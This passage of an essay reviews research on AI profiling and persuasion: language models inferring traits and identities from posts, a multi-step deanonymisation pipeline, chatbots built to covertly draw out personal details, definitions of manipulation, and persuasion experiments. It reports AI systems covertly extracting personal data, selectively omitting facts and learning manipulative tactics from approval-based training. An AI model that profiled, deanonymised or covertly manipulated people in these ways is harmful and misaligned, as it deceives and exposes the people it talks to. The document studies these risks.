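The 85.5% measures agreement with the researchers' own judgements, and only those they were at least "quite certain" about. That left 1,066 answers for 520 people, or about two of the eight traits per person. If someone's comments gave no hint of their income, the test left it out. GPT-4 found most of what a careful human reader would find, but the study cannot show how often such a reader would be right about a Reddit user picked at random.

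Later systems infer much more. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that inferred an average of 86 attributes for each Reddit user, with reported accuracies between 85% and 100%. Other researchers have since used inferred profiles in an experiment on unwitting Reddit users (described in a later section).

A better test compares the guesses with what people report about themselves. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with their age, gender and country. They removed messages in which people described themselves outright and had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, guess these traits from the rest. On F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms,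 Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender.

Those averages hide large errors for some groups. Llama misclassified half of the women as men and put no user aged 45 or over in the right age group. The gender score still looks respectable because it weights each group by its size, and the sample probably contained far more men than women. In one Indian subgroup, 174 of the 212 people were men.

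Before the filtering, 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information that users had volunteered, so often nobody would need to infer it. But only the company that runs a chatbot, and whoever it shares the logs with, can see a user's chat history, so a stranger on a forum has to work from public posts.

The evidence on personality is thinner. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) cites work by Peters and Matz in which language models predicted personality from social media posts about as well as programs trained specifically for the task. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cao and Kosinski had ChatGPT rate the personalities of 226 public figures. Its ratings agreed more closely with human ratings for better-known figures, probably because the model had been trained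 on more text about them, an advantage a manipulator would not have with an ordinary target.

### Opinions

People reveal their politics while writing about other things. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two language models on 3,511 members of a debating website who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and on about 2,000 Reddit users, whom they assigned to a party because that party's supporters consistently upvoted them. From a single text, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored an F1 of only 0.65 on the debating site and 0.62 on Reddit, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

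Combining several texts by the same person worked better. The model rated its confidence in each guess from 1 to 5, and for each person the researchers took a vote among only the guesses with the highest rating. With only non-political posts, this raised GPT-4o's score to 0.69 on the debating site and 0.80 on Reddit, compared with 0.75 and 0.83 for political posts. On the debating site, religion was nearly as revealing as politics, followed closely by science and health. Sport, music, fashion and films revealed less, though some cultural references, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla, were strong clues.

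The confidence ratings may be more useful to a manipulator than the averages, because they can be used to decide whom to leave alone. GPT-4o's F1 was above 0.8 even without pooling on the texts with the highest confidence ratings, but it did no better than chance on those with the lowest.

However, everyone in the sample was partisan enough to declare a party or win approval in a party's forum, so the test did not include undecided voters, whom a campaign might most want to find. A party label is also a crude guide to what someone thinks. The *ToMAP* persuader used estimates of how strongly its target held particular objections, and a persuader can't learn anything that specific just from knowing that someone votes Republican.

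### State of mind

Moods and suspicions change quickly, so old posts are little help and a program has to infer them from the conversation itself. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2025) used a small OpenAI model to mark whether comments on climate videos expressed a belief, an intention, a desire, an emotion or one of three other kinds of mental content. Compared with human annotation, the model's accuracy averaged 83%, but its F1 averaged only 0.66. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when the thing being looked for is rare. If one comment in ten expresses a desire, a program that never reports a desire is right 90% of the time but finds none of them. Recognising that a comment expresses emotion also falls far short of predicting what its writer would do next.

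Longer texts give a model more evidence about the writer. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model read 240 synthetic conversations and inferred an average of nine attributes from each. Its first guess was right for 74.6% of the mental health attributes and 80.4% of the demographic and economic ones. Real patients may disclose less about themselves than the invented patients in these conversations.

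Neither test covered the second-order belief that matters most in a fraud, whether the target has begun to suspect the speaker.

### The name behind a pseudonym

A manipulator who knows someone's identity can look up much else about them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each profile and asked it who the person was. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

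To search at a larger scale, they built a procedure with fixed steps. A language model summarises each account, and another program turns the summaries into lists of numbers so that it can quickly find the 100 most similar candidates. One model picks the most likely match, and a stronger one checks the choice and assigns a confidence score. They used this procedure to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When the confidence threshold was set so that 99% of its answers were correct, the procedure found 45% of the matches. An adaptation of an older method, which had linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%.

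Trivial details in people's comments can together reveal that two profiles belong to the same person. In a test on Reddit, Lermen and colleagues split each film fan's comments into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, meaning that nine in ten of the proposed matches were correct, they matched 3% of people whose two profiles had one film in common and 48% of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

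The researchers acknowledge that the Hacker News users were probably easier to identify than most people, because users who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to stay anonymous. A more realistic test used partly redacted transcripts of scientists describing their work to an AI interviewer. The agent appears to have identified 9 of the 33 scientists it tried to identify, though the researchers had to judge for themselves whether the matches were right.

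### Asking instead of reading

All of this is passive inference, in which software works from text that people have already written. A program in a conversation can also ask questions or steer the talk to draw out particular information, which researchers call active elicitation. *RPS* (2026) distinguishes between information that people volunteer, information that they reveal only when prompted, and information that they may prefer to withhold. Old posts are likely to contain plenty of the first kind, but getting the other two usually takes a conversation.

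Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that posed as a friendly companion while secretly trying to learn where the user lived, their age and their sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, and the researchers told the simulated users not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed right 59% of the time on average. It scored 68% for sex, where a coin toss would score about 50%, and 60% for location, which is much harder to guess by chance.

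King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* describes a study in which real users talked to chatbots built from ordinary Mistral and Llama models. Some asked for personal details directly, some offered the user a benefit and some relied on reciprocity. The chatbots got users to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information. According to CADE's *Study warns AI chatbots exploit trust to gather personal data*, emotional appeals were the most effective, and users who received them disclosed more while seeing less risk. Users often gave their age, location and job title, and sometimes details of their health or income.

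In a larger study by the Human Influence team at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, 16,000 people played games of deception in which they stood to gain by keeping information from an AI partner. Gausen (2025) described the work in a talk titled *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, and called the systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets but gave no figure for the margin. Revealing a secret in a game has less serious consequences than revealing a bank password, but these players had a motive to hold back that most people chatting online lack. The AI Security Institute has since warned that people who do not know whether they are talking to a person or an AI may share sensitive information more freely.

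Models seem to be worse at asking the right questions than at using the answers. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) had assistants write summaries to suit a user's unstated tastes. Success rates often approached 100% when users volunteered their preferences, but were much lower when users only answered the assistants' questions.

### What wrong guesses cost

An accurate program can still be wrong about most of the people it picks out. Suppose a program looks for people with a gambling problem on a forum with 10,000 members, 5% of whom have one. If it correctly classifies 85% of the members with a gambling problem and 85% of those without, it will pick out 425 people who have a problem and 1,425 who don't.

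- Of the 500 gamblers, it flags 425.
- Of the other 9,500 members, it wrongly flags 15%, or 1,425.

It has flagged 1,850 people, and 1,425 of them, or 77%, have no gambling problem.

Most people on the list are not gamblers, but that may matter little to a manipulator. Approaching everyone on it reaches 425 gamblers in 1,850 conversations, whereas reaching as many by approaching members at random would take 8,500, more than four times as many.

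The list is a less reliable guide to what to say. Suppose a general message works on 10% of people, while a message about gambling debts works on 40% of gamblers and 5% of everyone else. The gambling message works on 13% of the people on the list, so it is worth using. But if it puts off everyone who doesn't gamble, it works on only 9%, and the manipulator would do better with the general message.

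The rest of the harm falls on the 1,425 people who do not gamble. They may receive months of offers for high-interest loans, and they cannot correct a profile that they do not know exists. If the program guesses a person's name, the consequences of a mistake can be much worse, for example when a government links a dissident's account to the wrong citizen.

Base rates also limit how reliably software can identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts. Many of these accounts have no counterpart in the database being searched, so any match found for them is false. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a true match, their procedure could still find 9% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct. This estimate deserves little weight. By their own formula, it requires a false match for only about one in a million accounts that have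 no true match, and they tested the procedure on about 5,000 such accounts. If the real false-match rate were one in 5,000, a test of that size would show no false matches more than a third of the time, yet only about 4% of the reported matches would be correct. Lermen and colleagues also note that such estimates are unstable when matches are rare. A government running the procedure on a whole forum might not check each match by hand, as someone looking for one particular person could.

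### Are the profiles just stereotypes?

Sceptics can object that such a program models a type of person and contains little information about the individual. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of Llama's explanations for its guesses and found that it relied on four assumptions: that technical topics indicate a man, technical skill a Westerner, fluent English an American and contemporary interests a young person. It misidentified the nationality of about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often guessing that they were American or British. A middle-aged programmer in Lahore who asks ChatGPT to debug her code could easily be classified as a young American man, and a message tailored to that profile is unlikely to persuade her.

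The objection holds for many individuals, but a stereotype that often fails can still be better than nothing. Llama's guesses were much more accurate than simple baselines, and a manipulator who contacts thousands of people only needs to do better on average. Some of the errors would also be easy to avoid. Nobody in the sample lived in the United States or Britain, and an operator working in Pakistan could tell the model which country it was. Some inferences also don't rely on stereotypes. Mentioning a hook turn does point to Melbourne, and the procedure for naming people uses unusual combinations of details.

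A chatbot can also test its guess. If it addresses the programmer in Lahore as a young American, she may well correct it and so reveal more about herself, whereas a profile compiled from her old posts would have kept the error.

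## When tailored influence becomes manipulation

A program that has worked out someone's age, politics and worries can use that information to explain a mortgage clearly or to sell a bad one. The third premise of the misuse argument is that some tailored influence is manipulation. Philosophers and AI researchers mostly agree that fraud is manipulation. They disagree about whether a program manipulates someone when it uses a private profile to choose a true and relevant argument, which is the case that depends most on opponent modelling.

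### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Suppose the residents of a town are arguing online about a flood barrier. A campaigner wants one of them, Ruth, to sign a public petition for it, but she thinks it costs too much. He has four options:

- Persuasion: he shows her that the last flood cost the town more than the barrier would.
- Deception: he tells her that insurers will abandon her street if the petition fails, which he has made up.
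- Coercion: he threatens to send her employer some embarrassing old posts unless she signs.
- Manipulation: he has gathered from her posts that she feels guilty about neglecting her elderly mother, so he waits for a stormy night and asks how she would live with herself if the river rose.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as offering reasons that the other person can evaluate. Coercion leaves someone with only one acceptable option. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a coercer leaves the victim's judgement intact and relies on it. Ruth signs under threat because signing has become her best option.

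Deception is an attempt to give someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, and it can be done using only true statements. In Carroll and colleagues' example, someone tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

Both papers treat deception as one kind of manipulation. But the message on the stormy night need not contain or suggest anything false, so a definition of manipulation has to explain what else is wrong with it.

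### What makes influence manipulative

Susser and colleagues argue that the fault in manipulation is that it is hidden. They define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting a vulnerability in how that person decides. The target is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it. Vulnerabilities include biases that most people share, such as following the crowd, and personal ones, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. This account fits online profiling well. One of their examples is a leaked Facebook document about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never targeted advertisements this way.

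Open guilt trips are the standard objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk borrows a case in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but she cancels the trip anyway. Klenk adds a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she starts to doubt her decision not to have children. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use guilt openly have usually tried to hide it and failed, but that is hard to believe of the father.

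Klenk also objects that, if manipulation must be hidden, a trick stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it, and a victim who doesn't see through it seems partly to blame. This objection is weaker, because Susser and colleagues treat attempted concealment as the central feature of manipulation, so discovery only means that the attempt failed.

In a 1996 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it is fixed on something that matters little to the choice. The ideals that count are the manipulator's own, so the campaigner manipulates Ruth if he thinks her guilt is excessive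 and intensifies it anyway.

Noggle's definition does not require secrecy, but it still does not cover the father who thinks that his daughter ought to feel guilty. It also has trouble with a teenager who nags a parent into buying her a phone, because she has not given the parent a false belief or an unsuitable feeling. In 2025 Noggle proposed that manipulators induce mistakes, and he counted giving in against one's better judgement as a mistake. This covers nagging only if people who yield to pressure are acting against their better judgement. The parent may instead have decided that ending the nagging is worth buying a phone.

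Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, and very little else. It excludes Ruth's case, because she can still think on a stormy night. A looser version covers any influence that works by non-rational means, but it would also make graphic pictures of smoking damage and dressing smartly for a job interview manipulative.

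Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless. They want someone to do, think or feel something, but do not care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. A manipulator can therefore use excellent arguments. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who cares nothing for the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it, because that wins elections. Under Noggle's 1996 definition she is not a manipulator, since the voters end up with reasonable beliefs. Klenk's definition also covers parents who coax a small child without giving reasons. He accepts this drawback because he does not think that manipulation is wrong by definition.

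His test fits trained persuaders uncomfortably well. Han and colleagues rewarded *ToMAP* mainly for raising the target's agreement, so its training favoured good arguments only where they raised agreement more than bad ones did.

### Criteria for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues discuss four criteria for manipulation that researchers could apply to software, but do not settle on a definition. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so earns it more reward in training. It has *intent* if its behaviour can be explained as the result of planning towards some objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and *harm* is whatever leaves them worse off.

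Each criterion causes trouble as a requirement:

- A system may never learn to act on an incentive, and a program with random settings could in principle manipulate someone by a fluke.
- Without a requirement of intent, a program that stumbles on a harmful trick once, while trying things out, counts as a manipulator.
- Covertness comes in degrees. Ruth might know that she is talking to a program but have no idea how it chooses its arguments.
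- Harm depends on values. If a country registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, it relies on people's inertia, and some would call that a benefit and others an affront to their autonomy.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulative outputs, so a developer can look for them without settling what a program intends. To count as manipulative, an output must be likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. It must also be likely to damage the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision.

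Influence can cause harm through its process or through its outcome. Suppose a chatbot gives someone sound reasons to eat better, and that person develops an eating disorder. The outcome is harmful even though the process was not. With manipulation, the process itself is harmful, whether or not anything bad follows.

A definition based on outputs is awkward to apply to mixed cases, such as El-Sayed and colleagues' example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. It also offers no obvious way to detect a fault in why someone chose a message when the message itself is fine. El-Sayed and colleagues accordingly rank personalisation as the least risky of the six mechanisms they examine, and deception and lack of transparency as the most risky. But they add that personalisation can make the other mechanisms more effective. Fearmongering,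 for example, may work better on someone prone to anxiety.

They focused on process partly because a bad process probably leads to bad outcomes. Later work from the same group gives this only limited support. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. But a manipulative message that fails may still wrong its recipient. The paper also describes manipulation as *deliberately* getting round someone's capacity to reason, which makes intent matter again.

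### Five hard cases

The definitions are easiest to compare on cases where the answer is not obvious. Most of these again involve Ruth.

- Fitted argument: a program infers that Ruth worries about her mother, whose ground-floor flat has flooded before. It tells her, truthfully, that the barrier would protect the flat.
- Selective facts: the program says, truthfully, that the barrier would protect 200 homes. It leaves out that her mother's is not one of them, because its operator wants Ruth to assume that it is.
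- Undisclosed bot: a program with a human name and photograph posts a fair and complete case for the barrier.
- Flattering chatbot: a chatbot openly labelled as the campaign's tells Ruth that she is the best-informed person on the forum, which is insincere, and then asks her to sign.
- Doctor: a doctor explains an operation to a frightened patient in simple words and a calm voice. She gives both the survival rate and the death rate, starting with survival.

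The table assumes that nobody ends up worse off except in the selective-facts case, where Ruth helps to pay for a barrier that does nothing for her mother. It applies the looser version of bypassing reason and treats all four of Carroll and colleagues' criteria as necessary, which is the strictest way to combine them. The verdicts are applications of the definitions, since these exact cases do not appear in the sources.

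| Is it manipulation? | Fitted argument | Selective facts | Undisclosed bot | Flattering chatbot | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Probably | Yes | Depends | Depends | No |
| Falling short of ideals (Noggle, 1996) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Depends | Yes | Depends | Yes | No |
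| Four criteria (Carroll and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Manipulative output (El-Sayed and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The program's selective use of facts counts as manipulation under more of the definitions than any of its other tactics. Only the definition based on bypassing reason excludes it, because Ruth reasons perfectly well from what the program has told her.

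The undisclosed bot causes more disagreement. Its operator wants Ruth to hold a false belief about who is speaking. That meets Noggle's definition, and El-Sayed and colleagues classify misrepresented identity as deception. For Susser and colleagues, the verdict depends on whether the bot exploits her trust in a supposed neighbour. If she would have found the same argument just as convincing from a machine, the disguise did not affect her decision, though she may still resent it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the covert experiment on Reddit users, observes that such programs blur the boundary between personal speech and engineered influence.

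On Susser and colleagues' account, the flattering chatbot manipulates Ruth only if she does not recognise its praise as a tactic. Its label discloses that it is a chatbot, but not that the compliment is insincere.

Under the looser version of the bypassing-reason account, the doctor is manipulating her patient, because her tone of voice is not an argument. Under the other accounts she is not, since she is calming a fear that would get in the way of his judgement. They might count it as manipulation if she mentioned only the survival rate to get his consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% death rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. Defenders of such framing say that a doctor has to put one figure first. The encyclopedia replies that passengers on a crowded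 train cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not entitle anyone to push a rival off the train.

Premise 3 does not depend on which of these definitions is correct. Shlomo Cohen, a philosopher who thinks that manipulation has no necessary conditions, still recognises clear examples of it, and posing as Ruth's bank to frighten her into moving her savings is surely one. But the table challenges the view that opponent modelling is the central problem. On most accounts, inventing a neighbour or concealing a fact is manipulation whether or not the manipulator uses a profile. The fitted argument is the case that depends on the profile, and on four of the six accounts it is not manipulation.

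### Is using a private model wrong in itself?

Some people would still object to the fitted argument, because the program knows so much about Ruth and she knows nothing about the program. Susser and colleagues observe that knowing a person's interests, health and finances gives the knower considerable influence over them. Carroll and colleagues add that people cannot consent to covert influence. An argument from asymmetric knowledge can be built on these two points:

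1. The program uses a model of Ruth to choose what she reads.
2. Ruth cannot see the model, so she can neither correct it nor allow for its effect on her.
3. People cannot consent to influence that they do not know about, and they may fail to resist it.
4. Such influence undermines their autonomy, meaning their ability to decide for their own reasons.
5. Using a private model to influence someone is therefore wrong in itself, even if every message is true and helps that person.

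This seems to count too much as manipulation, because anyone who speaks considerately models their listener. The doctor forms a private impression of how frightened her patient is that he cannot inspect. El-Sayed and colleagues think a speaker may have a responsibility to fit sound arguments to the listener. In their view, arguing in jargon that the listener cannot follow is not rational persuasion.

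It is also doubtful that influence makes people less autonomous just because it is hidden. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss points out that a manipulated person still makes a choice. Ruth can still check whether the barrier would protect her mother's flat, whatever led the program to mention it.

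Someone who accepts the argument could reply that the doctor differs from the program in ways that matter. Her patient came to her for advice, can form his own impression of her, and can ask why she is telling him something. She could even tell him that she slowed down because he looked scared, and her explanation would still work just as well. A campaigner who told Ruth, "I mentioned your mother because your posts suggest that you feel guilty about her," would probably lose the signature. Imagining this kind of disclosure helps test whether an influence depends on secrecy. But an influence can pass the test and still be manipulative, as in the case of Klenk's marketing expert, who knew exactly what the advertisers were doing.

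These differences concern how someone uses a model and whether the other person can question it, so they do not show that private modelling is wrong in itself. They do support a narrower worry. A program that fits every argument to Ruth is likely to leave out whatever might put her off, so over a long conversation she hears only a selection of the relevant facts.

Suppose Ruth starts at even odds on whether the barrier is worth its cost, and there are six independent relevant facts, three that each double the odds in favour and three that each halve them. If she hears all six, her odds stay even. If the program mentions only the favourable three, the odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%, even though the program has said nothing false. A profile makes this easier because it helps the program predict which omissions she won't notice. Li and colleagues' homeowner program used estimates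 of what a burglar knew in much the same way.

If Ruth knew that a campaign had chosen the facts, she could discount them. So hiding whom the program serves may do more damage than hiding the profile.

### Can a program with no intentions manipulate?

Noggle and Susser and colleagues all hold that manipulation requires intent, and it is unclear whether a program can have any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different versions of a website and keeps whichever sells most. It could settle on a design that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it deliberately. One response is to drop the intent requirement. Another is to keep it and conclude that the algorithm does not manipulate anyone, or does so only in a looser sense. Klenk asks whether the system operates with any concern for showing people reasons.

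Carroll and colleagues avoid the question of whether software has a mind. One definition they discuss treats an action as intended if the system performed it, had alternatives and expected it to do at least as well as any of them. This definition is clear but hard to apply to language models, because researchers usually cannot observe a model's expectations and goals directly.

The problem is less pressing when a human operator misuses the program. If the campaigner tells a program to play on Ruth's guilt, the intention is his and the program is his instrument, as a forged letter would be. He might instead tell it only to collect as many signatures as possible, and never learn that it had started using her guilt without being told to. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means, and the campaigner would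 meet both conditions. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists further ways to attribute an intention to an AI system, including by its designers' aims, the product's purpose and its foreseeable effects.

Intent is harder to judge when nobody has asked a program to manipulate anyone. Carroll and colleagues, who concentrate on these cases, warn that a system trained to win approval or hold attention may learn manipulative behaviour because it earns more reward. A company that ignored signs of this would be reckless by Baron's standard. If the company had no reason to suspect it, the system could treat its users the same way without anyone having intended it or been reckless.

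## Whether knowing the person makes a message more persuasive

The second premise of the misuse argument is that a manipulator with a model of the target can influence them more than the best single message sent to everybody would. Conversations with AI systems change people's opinions, and in recent experiments they did so more than conversations with expert human persuaders. Most of that effect does not seem to depend on knowing the person. In the largest study, personal information added less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 100. Smaller experiments leave open whether personal information matters more when a wrong remark has serious consequences.

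### How persuasive AI conversation is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a program. A comparison group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

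The human persuaders ranged from ordinary crowd workers to 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 later returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The table gives each group's average effect relative to the comparison group, and how much larger the AI systems' effect was than that group's.

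| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p compared with an unrelated chat, and Claude raised it by 21.3p. The stakes were tiny, but the money was real and the canvassers were doing their usual job.

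Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

Elections are a harder test of persuasion because people usually care more about their vote than about a policy they have barely considered. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences.

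*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), an earlier summary of the field, found no clear AI advantage. It combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. However, its search for studies ended in May 2025, five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single message with no conversation. The results also varied so much between studies that the average describes few of them well. Only one of the seven studies tried personalisation, so the meta-analysis provides almost no evidence on premise 2.

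### Why the AI systems won

The 2026 experiments suggest that the AI systems succeeded mainly because of how much they wrote. The systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect.

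Paying attention to the listener did not give the human persuaders a similar advantage. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from restricting the AI, because the human persuaders chose their own approach and described it themselves.

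One possible reason why making more claims is more persuasive is that the persuader is more likely to include one that the particular listener finds convincing. If one claim in ten would persuade a given listener, and the persuader doesn't know which, twelve claims will include at least one convincing claim 72% of the time, and 37 claims will do so 98% of the time. A program that can make 37 claims in a quarter of an hour therefore has little need to model the listener beforehand to work out which one to use.

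### A profile of six facts

The figure most often quoted in favour of personalisation, 81.2%, comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The study involved 600 short online debates with 900 people. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to choose more convincing arguments.

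Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers compared the odds of ending up with higher agreement with the opponent's side. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The baseline in the table is a debate against a person who had no profile.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
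| GPT-4 without the profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with the profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 given a profile with a human persuader given none, so it combines the effect of the profile with any difference between GPT-4 and people. This makes it easy to misread. For example, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and as a sign of consensus that personalisation is decisive.

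Premise 2 depends on the comparison between GPT-4 with the profile and GPT-4 without it. The odds were 48.7% higher with the profile, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. The original paper called this difference statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error and that the correct p-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They now say the comparison cannot establish that personalisation helped.

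If half of the people who debated plain GPT-4 had reached some level of agreement, the estimate implies that 60% would have done so against GPT-4 with the profile, though the interval ranges from 49% to 69%. Odds can also make a change sound bigger than it is. In a separate experiment on political persuasion, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a 48% increase in odds that amounted to an average shift of only 3.5 percentage points.

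The debate trial had only 150 debates in each of its four groups, too few to rule out either a large benefit from the profile or no benefit. GPT-4's arguments with and without the profile were very similar on the measures of style the researchers checked, so comparing the texts does not settle the question either.

The length limit in Salvi and colleagues' trial may have favoured personalisation. GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it could not pile up claims as the AI systems in the 2026 experiments did. A persuader with room for only a few arguments has more reason to choose them carefully. This is a guess, because the researchers did not vary the length.

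### Real opinions instead of demographics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had the numbers that the debate trial lacked. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They also gave the models something more useful than age and party, namely the participant's own rating of the issue and a written explanation of it. They used this information in three ways:

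- **Prompting:** they added the rating and the explanation to the model's instructions.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained models further on successful conversations, together with the participants' ratings, explanations and nine demographic and political facts.
- **Choosing replies:** they trained a second program, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would change the participant's mind. It used the same personal information to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn.

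Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points on the 0–100 scale, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No single method of personalisation added more than 1 point. The average effect of a conversation was 9.4 points, so personalisation increased it by about a twentieth. Several other changes increased persuasion much more.

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, average of all methods | 0.43 |
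| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Reward model choosing replies, in open models | 2.32 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |

Two of the tested strategies depend on paying attention to the listener. Moral reframing puts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing asks about the listener's experiences and responds to them without judgement. Both did significantly worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

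This is the best evidence against premise 2, because the sample was large and the profile contained the sort of information a persuader would want. But even without a profile, the model could use what the person said during the conversation, including their objections, over an average of seven turns. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the effect of adding a profile to a conversation, and the effect of everything a persuader learns about a listener could be larger.

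The reward model uses the conversation so far to predict how the person will respond to the next message, which makes it an opponent model under Albrecht and Stone's definition. Even without any personal file, it made the open models more persuasive by 2.32 points. Part of that gain may have come from predicting how the individual would respond, and part from learning which replies work on almost everyone, but the experiment does not separate the two. Using the reward model to choose replies helped the leading commercial models much less, by 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar.

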